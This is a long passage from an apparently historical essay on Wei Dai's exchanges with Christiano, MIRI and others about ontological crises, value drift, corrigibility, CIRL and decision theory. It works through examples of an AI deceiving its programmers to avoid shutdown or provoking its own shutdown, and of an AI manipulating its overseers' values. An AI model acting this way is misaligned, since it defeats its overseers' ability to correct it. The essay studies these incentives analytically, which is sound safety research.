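The designer had the stronger argument on this point. Wei Dai was comparing designs detailed enough to criticise with a program that nobody knew how to write, and he assumed that the program's mistakes would show up while it was weak. But the designer's safeguard is better suited to malicious code than to bad philosophy. An overseer can recognise an attack on the computer when an agent points it out, but she can't recognise a wrong verdict on insects in the same way, and the older agent may have made the same mistake.

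They also disagreed about how much the checking would slow the work. The designer guessed that a careful project would be perhaps 1 per cent less productive than a careless one. Wei Dai thought that explaining an improvement to a cautious overseer could easily take more work than inventing it. The designer proposed that the overseer demand explanations at random. If an explanation takes 100 times as much work as the improvement, but the overseer asks for one only once in 10,000 cases, it adds 1 per cent on average. Wei Dai objected that the AI would still have to predict the overseer's judgement in all the other cases.

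His example of a hidden disadvantage was the AI that trains other programs. If its overseer isn't sure whether negative feedback is morally bad, it has to avoid building many such programs, and a less scrupulous rival will overtake it. The designer replied that if the most efficient method really is immoral, no scheme for controlling AI can solve that problem. If the overseer is only unsure, the AI loses the time needed to settle the question. Given the policies available at the time, the designer thought an owner would need to answer no more than about a dozen such questions to secure well over 99 per cent of the value at stake, and that even a billion would be manageable. This assumes that the owner knows the answers, since the AI gains nothing by asking her whether negative feedback can harm a program if she doesn't know.

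## Warnings that human values could be corrupted, 2012–2016

An AI that takes its philosophy from human minds, like the black-box design in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, needs people whose values are worth consulting. Wei Dai doubted that its builders could count on having such people. People's values might stop making sense once people understood the world better. Those with unusually simple or short-sighted values might win most of the future through competition. An obedient AI might still change what its owners want. Only the last is value corruption in the strict sense, and solving one problem would not solve the others.

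### Values that refer to an outdated picture of the world

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, school physics and a crude psychology of people and pets, and its utility function scores states of that model. A prankster then replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function only accepts a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

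The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a Singularity Institute paper. When an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology. The agent can't make plans until it has resolved this crisis.

Wei Dai argued that people are in much the same position as the robot. Their everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and their values refer to those things. Pain works like a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

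People can learn physics without breaking down because they keep their old model of the world, along with the values that refer to it, and use physics only for particular calculations. Wei Dai thought this was rather clever, since nobody has to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. But he didn't expect it to work in a future where people might run as software, copy themselves many times or merge into group minds. For example, someone who believes everyone should get an equal vote would have to decide whether each copy gets one.

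Some readers saw no crisis. One said they had no difficulty eating apples after learning that apples consist of atoms. Another asked for a current example of a serious moral problem of this kind, and someone replied by asking when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters, and whether animals can.

A more technical objection was that people's values already apply to the physical world. Let f be the process by which a brain turns a state of the world, w, into a mental model, and let v turn that model into a value judgement. Then v(f(w)) evaluates physical states directly, so nobody has to invent a translation. This explains why people can still value apples after learning that they are made of atoms, but it also preserves every fault in the old model. If someone's model doesn't label foreigners as people, the combined function won't either. If the model has no sensible way to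 represent two merged minds, the function has no sensible value for them.

Wei Dai also considered that there might be no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values, and there may be none because evolution put human models together haphazardly. In that case, he thought, nihilism would be a legitimate response. One reader thought it more likely that far too many translations would fit, since a great many rules for moving particles around would still have the robot collecting change.

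Having too many translations may comfort a person who would be happy with any of them, but it makes the problem of influence worse, because whoever picks the translation also picks the values. An AI could lead people towards one translation without contradicting anything they already believed.

Wei Dai did not think losing faith in God was a good example of an ontological crisis, because a world of people and matter without gods is much like a world with gods in it. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of a believer who cares about avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Even a tiny difference in the chance of displeasing God outweighs all her other preferences, so they almost never affect her choices. If she stops believing, those preferences suddenly determine everything she chooses, although she has never had to work out what they are.

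He ended by raising a hopeful possibility to explore. If several moral puzzles are cases of one problem, a general algorithm for moving from any ontology to another might solve them together.

### Competition and value drift

Value drift was part of Wei Dai's disagreement with Christiano in the 2013 thread under *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. Wei Dai had written the post for Yudkowsky, so it assumed that an AI could improve itself very quickly. If rapid self-improvement was hard, he thought the main danger would be competition among many people and AIs, which would get worse once people could easily copy AIs and brain emulations. He thought that only a "singleton", a single power in control of the world, could prevent the resulting value drift. He doubted that humanity would create one before much of the drift had happened or before space colonisation made a singleton impossible.

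Christiano didn't see the connection. He thought the difficulty was passing on values that are hard to write down, and that people could work on that with or without a world power.

Wei Dai explained that he meant the values of humanity as a whole. Some people think their values are easy to give to an AI. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, can build an AI with that goal immediately, while somebody who cares about friendship, justice and much else will hesitate. People with short planning horizons can also start early. For example, a researcher who wants academic fame doesn't mind if his AI fails to carry his values into the distant future. Both groups gain resources sooner and make more successors than people who wait. Wei Dai wasn't sure the argument was original and thought he might have read it in Bostrom.

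Christiano conceded that a singleton would help if people couldn't stay in control of their AIs, since it could ban the technology. But he argued that the same argument applies to dangerous progress in biology or physics, and would have applied to early explosives, because a world power that slows progress makes any technological risk easier to handle. He thought this was "a very far cry" from showing that only a singleton could prevent drift.

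Wei Dai replied that he was making a different argument, which would hold even if control was possible. He expected AI to advance in spurts as its architecture changed, and he thought much of the safety work for an architecture could begin only once it existed. After each advance, careful people would stop to develop new safety methods while others deployed the new AIs immediately. Because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could leave careful people far behind. Even if they kept all their property on Earth, their share of the future would shrink as most new wealth went to AIs that were uncontrolled or had simple values.

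As an invented example, suppose careful people own 90 per cent of the world's wealth and increase it by 20 per cent a year, while everybody else's grows by 25 per cent. The two groups are equally rich after about 54 years, and after a century the careful group has about 13 per cent. If the others' wealth grows by only 20.2 per cent a year, they take more than 1,300 years to catch up. Wei Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how much caution slows growth, which neither man had measured, and on what the careful people want. In the first case, they are still about 80 million times richer after a century than when they started. That is plenty for anyone who wants a good life on Earth, but a poor result for someone who wants most of the universe to contain something valuable.

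Wei Dai asked Christiano where this model went wrong and what alternative he could suggest. The public exchange stopped there. A reader later asked whether the two had discussed it at the September workshop, but got no answer in the thread.

In a later discussion, Christiano said a good outcome might require very good coordination. He thought a singleton was likely eventually, probably by the time wages fell below what people need to live on, or soon after. But he didn't want a method for controlling AI to depend on having one. He thought a world government and many competing firms would face essentially the same control problem. Another participant pointed out that a singleton might lock in bad values.

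### An AI that asks its owner

That discussion was about Christiano's plan for safe AI, in which people train a weak AI, use it to help train a stronger one, and repeat. The AI would defer to its owners' views and have a rough idea of how they wanted to reflect and to handle their uncertainty in the meantime. It would not need to be good at philosophy. Wei Dai thought this would be hard to achieve and would leave the owners vulnerable even if it worked.

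He described an owner whose AI receives a proposal from a trading partner. The two sides would merge their AIs into a new design and divide control of it according to their present bargaining power. The proposal comes with arguments that the new design is safer and the division fair, and a warning that the owner's bargaining power falls with every second of delay. Her AI finds no obvious flaw, but it can't evaluate some of the arguments and doesn't know whether she would approve of the result after full reflection. So it asks her, and advises her not to read the arguments because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate her.

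In this case the owner's AI has done nothing wrong, but she must either make a permanent decision about her values without seeing the arguments or read them and risk being manipulated. Wei Dai also imagined an owner whose own AI recommends that she adopt a fixed utility function and stop being consulted, and argues persuasively that the function captures what she values. He suspected that most people would agree. He also worried that great power would distort people's judgement, for instance if they could act as gods in a simulated world.

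Christiano compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than his employer. He saw no reason why such an employee couldn't leave philosophical questions to the employer. Wei Dai asked how the employee would recognise those questions, given that most people don't notice that they ought to feel confused about ethics or decision theory. Christiano asked whether a brilliant employee's ignorance of philosophy does great damage today.

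As for the time pressure, Christiano thought an AI that could learn good enough answers would need its owners' guidance only during training. If the AI couldn't learn them, he didn't see how any other method would avoid the pressure. He liked the merger example and hadn't thought of bargaining in this way before. He generally saw no way for a philosophical mistake to cost an owner control of her AI, except in cases like this one, where an argument persuades her to give control away. He thought such examples showed that philosophy mattered more than he had assumed, not that his approach to control was wrong.

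### What MIRI meant by corrigibility

MIRI did its own work on AIs that influence their operators. Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote *Corrigibility* (2015) with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI released the paper in October 2014, and its announcement, *New paper* (2014), described corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research.

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It has to tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

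Most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose it maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it another one, U*. Letting them fix the mistake would be a bad outcome according to U, so the AI has an incentive to make them believe that U is already U*. Soares and colleagues thought that adding a penalty for deception to U would not solve this, because the AI would look for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that fell outside the definition of deception. They thought builders should avoid making an AI that runs such a search at all, even if the builders expected the search to fail.

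They studied a simple case in which the AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives its normal utility. If somebody does, it receives a fixed reward for shutting down. The size of that reward is difficult to choose.

In a simple example, honest behaviour is worth 10 if the AI keeps running, and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. Deceiving them lowers the chance of a press to a tenth but reduces the value of running to 9. If the reward for shutting down is 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and deception 8.1, so the AI deceives them. If the reward is 20, the AI has an incentive to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Raising the chance of a press to nine tenths, with the same loss in the value of running, has an expected value of 18.9, compared with 15 for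 honesty. If the reward is 10, the same as for running normally, the AI gains nothing by changing the chance of a press in either direction.

This calculation concerns one kind of influence, an action that requires the AI to give something up and changes the chance that people will press a button. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that many manipulative actions don't fit this description and that some innocent ones do. For example, an AI might reassure its programmers by taking extra trouble to make its successor corrigible.

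The definition doesn't cover sincere arguments that mislead. Suppose the AI doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, and its owner asks whether insects matter morally. It gives her the best argument it knows, which contains a mistake that neither of them can see. She changes her mind and will regard her new view as an improvement. The AI hasn't manipulated or deceived her, and it has no incentive that needs fixing.

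The definition of corrigibility also doesn't protect people who reflect badly, because it leaves the creators to judge what counts as a correction. If they talk themselves into a cruel morality and want the AI to serve it, a corrigible AI lets them make the change. Corrigibility allows this because a machine that overruled its makers whenever it thought they had reasoned badly would be very hard to fix. It still gives people a chance to stop an AI that is influencing them badly, if someone notices while their judgement is sound.

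In the comments on his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai argued about this gap with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety. Shah expected a corrigible AI to take care not to corrupt its overseers' values if they were cautious and told it so. Wei Dai replied that the AI would need to ask them about many things, and that the questions themselves might corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI hold back the risky questions until it and the overseers had a theory of value corruption. Wei Dai thought that developing the theory was a hard philosophical problem, and that nobody was likely to undo any corruption that happened before it was ready.

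### Technology outpacing philosophy

In September 2016 the subject came up again on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a proposal from researchers at Berkeley. In CIRL, an AI tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from the person's actions.

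Armstrong feared that such an AI might force a person to confirm whichever values were easiest to satisfy. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, answered with an example. The AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a man likes heroin. It also thinks that, whatever happens, he will report his preference correctly 80 per cent of the time. Heroin is worth 5 to him if he likes it and −5 if he doesn't. Giving it to him therefore has an expected value of −1 and gives the AI no better information than asking him, so the AI doesn't do it. Christiano also argued that an AI has no reason to manipulate somebody's values if it treats them as a fact settled before its first action.

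Armstrong replied that the AI might have a bad model of human error. If a man at gunpoint says he is perfectly happy, an AI that assumes people are fully rational will conclude that he enjoys being threatened. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. His own argument also assumes that values are fixed, which is a large assumption. If a man's views on insects depend on which arguments he hears first, there may be no settled fact about his values for the AI to learn.

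Wei Dai highlighted Armstrong's remark that the AI would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, even though nobody can define what that means. It seemed to him that hardly anyone outside FHI, MIRI and LessWrong acknowledged the problem. The alternative he knew of was a system of people and AIs that preserved humanity's ability to eventually discover its values, but that didn't seem any easier to him.

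A forum member who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning said that researchers meant to use such methods to learn people's short-term preferences. AI assistants would then help people with nearly everything, and few researchers thought moral philosophy would benefit less than other work. Wei Dai worried that it would. Computers had helped first with activities people understood mathematically, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last, because people don't know what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how to recognise a correct answer. He added that most people might not know they had a problem, since they were confident of values that were wrong.

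Christiano asked whether technology outpacing philosophy was a problem that people could consider separately from other risks of AI. He accepted that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking, however quickly it happened. He was much more confident that control and metaphilosophy were separate problems, and that Wei Dai's concerns should not make him much less enthusiastic about his own approach to control.

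Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, agreed that the philosophy would probably take far too long to finish before building an AI. He thought researchers could build the AI first and design it to predict what uploaded people would conclude. But before that, somebody would have to work out what kind of thing an AI's values are, in terms general enough to represent conclusions that nobody expects.

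Wei Dai didn't say whether he considered the problems separate. He said he didn't want to discourage Christiano, who already knew about the philosophical difficulties, and he couldn't name an approach that would be a better use of Christiano's time. He objected to researchers who didn't mention the difficulties and so gave policymakers and colleagues the wrong impression.

Christiano's separation makes sense as a way to divide the work, since one group can develop methods of control while another studies philosophy. It is less convincing as a claim about the risks, because the owner in the merger example keeps control only as long as she judges the arguments well. A philosophical mistake can therefore undo a working method of control.

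Christiano mentioned another possibility, which he had gathered from a conversation with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped develop CIRL. People have preferences about how to deliberate, so an AI could learn those and carry out the deliberation, instead of learning people's views on every moral question directly. Christiano found this very reasonable. He added that he and Wei Dai had debated the point, but that he still didn't understand Wei Dai's position as well as he would like.

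## What MIRI's research agenda took from him, 2014–2018

In December 2014 MIRI published a technical agenda by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that set the direction of its research for the next few years. The agenda included Wei Dai's decision theory and the problems he had found in it, but not metaphilosophy.

The agenda begins with three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes its first version will inevitably contain. Four of the six research topics belong to the first question, under the name "highly reliable agent design". They cover modeling a world that contains the agent itself, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent can trust a more capable successor without simulating it first. The other two topics are tolerance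 of human error, which includes corrigibility, and learning what people value.

The split is uneven because Fallenstein and Soares chose problems that somebody could start on immediately, and most of those came from the first question. The rule is sensible for a small institute, but it excludes any problem that nobody knows how to begin. Wei Dai had written in 2013 that he saw no clear hint of how to proceed on metaphilosophy, so it could not qualify under this rule.

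### Why not let the machine fix its own decision theory?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), the agenda's paper on decision theory, calls for a formal definition of the best decision, even one that no computer could run, because tests don't show how a system will behave in situations its makers never imagined. In the paper's example, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that produces a regular signal instead turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

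Soares and Fallenstein used a blackmail story to answer the objection that a clever machine would notice the faults in its decision theory and correct them. In the story, a researcher can predict perfectly what an AI will do by reading its source code. He has written a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each, and the AI can disarm it only by paying him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it.

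Now suppose that the researcher already has the agent's original code but hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus, and that the agent can patch itself so that it will never pay. The causal agent rejects the patch. The researcher bases his prediction on his copy of the code, and nothing the agent does now can cause that copy to change. If the copy would reject the patch, he will release the virus anyway, and the patch would only raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. The agent might even pay $49 million to avoid being patched. It ignores the fact that the copy reasons exactly as it does. If the agent accepts the patch, so does the copy, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

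A self-improving agent that uses causal decision theory therefore fixes the theory only for problems that begin after the fix. This is a formal example of the kind of mistake Wei Dai worried about, because the agent is capable of correcting itself and free to do so, but by its own standards it has nothing to correct. The argument shows that a self-improving agent can keep a bad decision theory for reasons that follow from the theory itself. It assumes an idealised agent with complete knowledge of the world, so it doesn't show that a real AI would behave this way.

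### Two attempts to write UDT down

Soares and Fallenstein favoured UDT as the remedy and divided it into two ideas. One is to choose a policy before taking any observations into account, which is enough to make an agent refuse ordinary blackmail. They credited this idea to Wei Dai's 2009 post, although he moved to choosing whole policies only in 2010. They added that the philosopher David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing among policies and that Christopher Meacham had proposed a similar procedure in 2010.

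In the version with the stolen code, the agent also has to treat its decision as the output of an algorithm, so that the output of every copy changes with it. Soares and Fallenstein called this the second insight behind Wei Dai's theory and said that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had discovered it independently.

They then tried to state the theory exactly, first using a graph of what depends on what, with the agent's algorithm as one of the nodes. Nobody knew how to draw such a graph from a detailed description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, perhaps written in a different programming language. It would also have to work out how its choice affects an opponent who copies it 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

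Their second attempt replaced the graph with a search for proofs. The agent has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches its policies for one with a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that if its algorithm chooses this policy, the world-program produces this outcome. It adopts the first such policy it finds. In the blackmail story, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, but no such proof for paying, so it refuses. These proofs serve as the "mathematical intuition" that Wei Dai had left unspecified in 2009.

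This version fails in a simple case. Suppose a program can answer High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code makes it answer Low every time. Arithmetic proves that it never answers Medium. Because a false assumption implies anything, arithmetic also proves that if the program answers Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The search may then name Medium as the best choice. The fault disappears when the algorithm evaluates its own options. If it found a proof that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

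A second failure is closer to Wei Dai's work on bargaining. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who knows that the other player is a powerful UDT agent writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does, and its best reply is 1. The better predictor loses because the human, who couldn't predict anything in return, in effect moved first.

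Soares and Fallenstein said neither version was satisfactory. They also considered what to do if a powerful AI arrived before anyone had solved the problem. People might have the AI work out which decision theory they would have wanted if they had more time, but then they would have to trust it to make that decision well. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that current decision theory was good enough even for this. Wei Dai had raised the same difficulty about any AI that has to act before it has become a competent philosopher.

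### Prices for unproved statements

Soares and Fallenstein had hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, though none existed in 2015. MIRI's *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provided a partial one. It described an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities as it runs.

Ordinary probability theory can't do this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then every true statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies that it is. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

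Garrabrant and colleagues instead treated probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. An algorithm sets the prices, and traders buy and sell at them while a slow theorem-prover produces new results. A trader is any strategy that a computer can compute reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The algorithm is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

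Suppose the algorithm kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents, for ever larger n. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold one share for each digit would gain about 10 cents a share on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore lower its price to about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. It does this long before the theorem-prover reaches those digits.

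"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists and that its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. The inductor also has many other properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues called it theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing power, and its guarantees apply in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes.

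The theory still leaves open what an updateless agent should do with a mathematical fact. In the counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, paying is the better policy while the price of "the digit is even" stands at 50 cents. Once the theorem-prover has determined the digit, the price moves to zero or a dollar and paying looks like a loss, so an agent that acts on the latest prices refuses to pay.

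An agent that acts on the prices of some earlier day pays, but somebody has to choose the day. The earliest prices may be close to nonsense, because the theory guarantees so little about any particular date. If the chosen day is late, the market has already settled facts that the agent would have done better not to know when bargaining. Wei Dai had asked in 2012 which mathematical facts an agent should pretend not to know, and with a logical inductor this becomes the question of which day's prices to use.

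Scott Garrabrant, the paper's lead author, took up this problem in a forum post. In his version of a logically updateless agent, a copy with little computing power chooses the policy, and its more powerful later self carries it out. He pointed out that the limited agent would have wanted to build exactly this successor. The designer still has to decide which decision theory the limited agent uses to choose. Wei Dai commented that this seemed the "obvious" next step for UDT, and that he had proposed something similar, called UDT2, on a decision theory mailing list in 2011.

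Logical induction leaves a second gap, because it guarantees nothing about probabilities conditional on a false statement. To compare its options, an agent has to consider what would follow if its algorithm returned an output that it does not in fact return, and this supposition is a false mathematical statement. The market analogy suggests that the guarantee is missing because a conditional bet is called off when its condition fails, so no trader can profit from bad prices on it.

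### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, named this gap as perhaps the largest open problem in their subject. Their paper presents MIRI's decision theory in the terms of academic philosophy, and it lists Wei Dai's 2009 post among six earlier works with similar ideas. Causal decision theory, in their notation, picks the action *a* that maximises

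E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

and functional decision theory (FDT) picks the one that maximises

E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means changing one item in the agent's model and working out what changes as a result. The causal agent updates on x and then changes its physical act. The FDT agent changes the output of its own decision function for the input x, given its probabilities P and a graph G of what depends on what. Following Wei Dai, FDT uses the observation only to find which output to change, and does not rule out worlds where the agent would have observed something else.

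Their test case is another blackmailer, who demands $1,000 to stop a leak that would cost $1 million and who writes only to people he expects to pay. Suppose that 0.09 per cent of the time he wrongly expects a person who would refuse to pay. Being disposed to refuse then costs $900 on average, while being disposed to pay costs $1,000, because a person who would pay always gets a letter. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that he has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1 million. Anyone who thought it foolish to pay Omega after the coin had landed will think this foolish for the same reason.

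Yudkowsky and Soares simplified the theory by having the agent choose actions instead of policies. They said in footnotes that they prefer policies, and that as far as they could tell the difference matters only when there are several agents. Wei Dai's example of two copies who win only if they choose differently is such a case, so the published formula can bring back the fault he fixed in 2010.

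Somebody also has to supply the graph G. There are methods for inferring causes from observation, but nobody had one for inferring which facts depend logically on an algorithm's output. Wei Dai's theory had a gap in the same place eight years earlier, where he relied on the mathematical intuition. The gap matters most for agents who aren't copies of each other. In one of the paper's examples, ten people each receive $1 million if all of them spend $1,000 on voting. They all vote if they all know that everybody follows FDT. The paper gives no way to calculate how strongly the choices of two clever strangers depend on each other, a problem on which Yudkowsky and Wei Dai had got stuck in 2009.

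Yudkowsky and Soares said the difficulty was technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Wei Dai had wondered in 2013 whether the whole approach was wrong, in which case improving the graph would not help.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI, wrote that he was pretty sure MIRI's work was a very significant step forward for the philosophy of decision theory. He based this mostly on the judgment of a very small number of philosophers who had examined the work seriously, and he acknowledged that it had won fewer supporters in the profession than he would have expected.

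### From philosophy to mathematics

MIRI still hoped to turn its philosophical problems into mathematical ones. In 2014 a LessWrong reader complained that the institute wasn't interested in people who were good at philosophy, and so could neither avoid the ethical side of AI safety nor say anything cogent about it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose background was in philosophy, defended the policy. He placed Friendly AI somewhere between philosophy and mathematics, and thought computer scientists would discuss it more readily once it was further along. Writing an intuition down precisely also shows whether it is coherent.

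He expected work to move in both directions between philosophy and mathematics. Marcus Hutter moved from philosophy to mathematics when he turned his intuitions about intelligence into the equation for AIXI. Yudkowsky's objections then took a step back towards philosophy. One was the "anvil problem". AIXI does not model itself as part of the physical world, so it might drop an anvil on its own hardware without understanding what it would lose. Bensinger approved of such steps back, but thought the field then needed more steps towards mathematics. The reader replied that it is wasteful to formalise a concept that doesn't work, and that nobody can go from philosophy to mathematics "until you have philosophy".

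Wei Dai could find the fault in UDT1 only because he had written it as a formula, which supports Bensinger's point. But this approach works only for problems that someone can at least begin to formalise, and no one had a formula for deciding which beings count morally.

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, gave a fuller account of the reasons for agent foundations research, and Soares confirmed to her that it was similar to some of his main reasons. When people are confused about something like free will, she wrote, they can often resolve the confusion by working out what kind of algorithm would produce it. In her view, mainstream AI research tends instead to build systems that work without resolving the confusion. A neural network might learn to predict mathematical results while its designers learn little about logical uncertainty. Researchers who understand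 good reasoning can explain that their machine acts as it does because it takes the steps an idealised person would take. Without such an explanation, there is much less reason to believe that the machine is safe.

Taylor distinguished tasks where people can score an answer with less than about two weeks' work from tasks where they can't. Machine learning is suited to the first kind, but she thought simple rules of reasoning could carry over to the second, as when scientists make predictions about galaxies too distant to check. Christiano mostly agreed. If they were right, a machine that reasoned well in general might also reason well about ethics.

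Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He replied that people's views tend to diverge when they can't easily check their ideas, as in politics and religion. He guessed that even after someone found a workable approach, it would take many decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to extrapolate human values. He noted that decades after expected utility theory was invented, people were still confused about how it applies to bargaining and about what a prior is. Taylor's galaxy example is a weaker precedent than it looks, because astronomers can test their rules on nearer objects first, while philosophers have little to test theirs on.

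### Which approach had faced more criticism?

In 2017 Dewey mainly assessed the value of highly reliable agent design as a whole. He gave it about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers to build safe AI if it reached a high level of maturity. He knew of no complete set of axioms that had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system, and few AI researchers supported the work. He thought Christiano's proposal looked more promising. Developers could train a machine to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and it would pick up people's rules of thumb and sanity checks along with their logic.

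Soares replied that basic theory helps with many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has foreseen. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. But he didn't expect a serious flaw to lead straight to catastrophe. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would most likely be unable to make its system work, or would easily see that the system had the wrong goals but be unable to fix it. Wei Dai had long worried about a team that could not see that its system had the wrong goals. Soares's forecast is reasonable for goals that produce strange behaviour in tests, but a system with a wrong view about insects or digital minds might never behave in a way the team finds strange.

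In his comments on Dewey's assessment, Wei Dai questioned the comparison between MIRI's agenda and Christiano's approach, without defending the agenda's prospects. Christiano's approach was certainly among the most promising, he wrote, but it might look better than MIRI's only because it was less mature and had received less criticism. He estimated that people had discussed it online at least ten times less than MIRI's. Several researchers, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into it without writing down their objections, so each might think that the one problem he had found was "not so bad", unaware of all the others.

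Wei Dai again raised the problem of how a safe AI can keep up with rivals that use techniques its overseer forbids. He also noticed that Christiano had added notes to a March 2016 post of his own, and inferred from them that by the end of the year Christiano considered his approach more difficult than he had before.

Wei Dai also had doubts about the four technical advisers Open Philanthropy had consulted about its grant to MIRI: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. He pointed out that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. This matters because Dewey had called his advisers' opinion probably the biggest single piece of evidence for his view that AI researchers saw little in MIRI's work. The advisers may still have been right, and Christiano himself had started out following MIRI's approach. If a newer idea has survived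 less criticism than an older one, that is only a reason to be unsure about the newer one, and doesn't make the older one more likely to work.

Wei Dai agreed with MIRI on some points. He thought its research might draw the field away from opaque designs, which are hard to compete with safely because nobody understands how they work. He also shared its preference for replacing a faulty ideal rather than patching it, as UDT had replaced causal decision theory. But he thought a complete theory of agents would be of limited use to people. It might tell him to search through all his options for the one that scores highest on his utility function, which he couldn't do because he didn't have a utility function.

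### Would a finished agenda produce a philosopher?

In 2018 a LessWrong member argued that agent foundations was really about metaphilosophical competence. On this reading, MIRI aimed to define good reasoning so that people could judge whether an AI reasons well. The AI itself could be quite different from the theory, and nobody at MIRI meant to build it out of a decision theory module and a logical induction module. The writer's main example was logical induction. A trader could exploit a permanent mistake forever, so a reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion never gets permanently stuck in one.

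Wei Dai answered that MIRI was doing philosophy to solve particular problems, such as decision theory and logical uncertainty. He said this work would make an AI more rational in general but did not contribute directly to understanding philosophy itself. Even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, he wrote, it couldn't build an AI that was competent at philosophy or metaphilosophy, as he understood those terms.

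The writer admitted using the term loosely, but suspected that rationality and the two kinds of competence come together, so that enough of one brings the others. Philosophy, in this view, is like science with very sparse and noisy data. The data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and a theory succeeds if it fits most of them simply. The logical induction paper, for example, begins with a list of properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, then shows that a single criterion implies most of them. The writer thought a sufficiently rational machine would not get confused by philosophy the way people do.

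Wei Dai found this plausible but was not very convinced. Somebody could discover an algorithm for philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. A robot could have a module that works out what rationality is but is connected only to a loudspeaker, so the robot would behave as before. He also asked where the intuitions come from. People start with different ones, and having good ones seems to be a large part of being a good philosopher, but rationality doesn't obviously supply them. And since philosophers have no agreed foundations, anyone can reject a theory by rejecting its assumptions.

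Logical induction supports Wei Dai's side better than the writer's. A trader can profit from the market's mistakes because the theorem-prover establishes which statements are true, and the shares then pay out. No comparable process establishes whether insects matter morally, so a reasoner could be wrong about them forever without losing money and still meet the logical induction criterion.

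## MIRI's changes of plan and the later argument over them, 2015–2026

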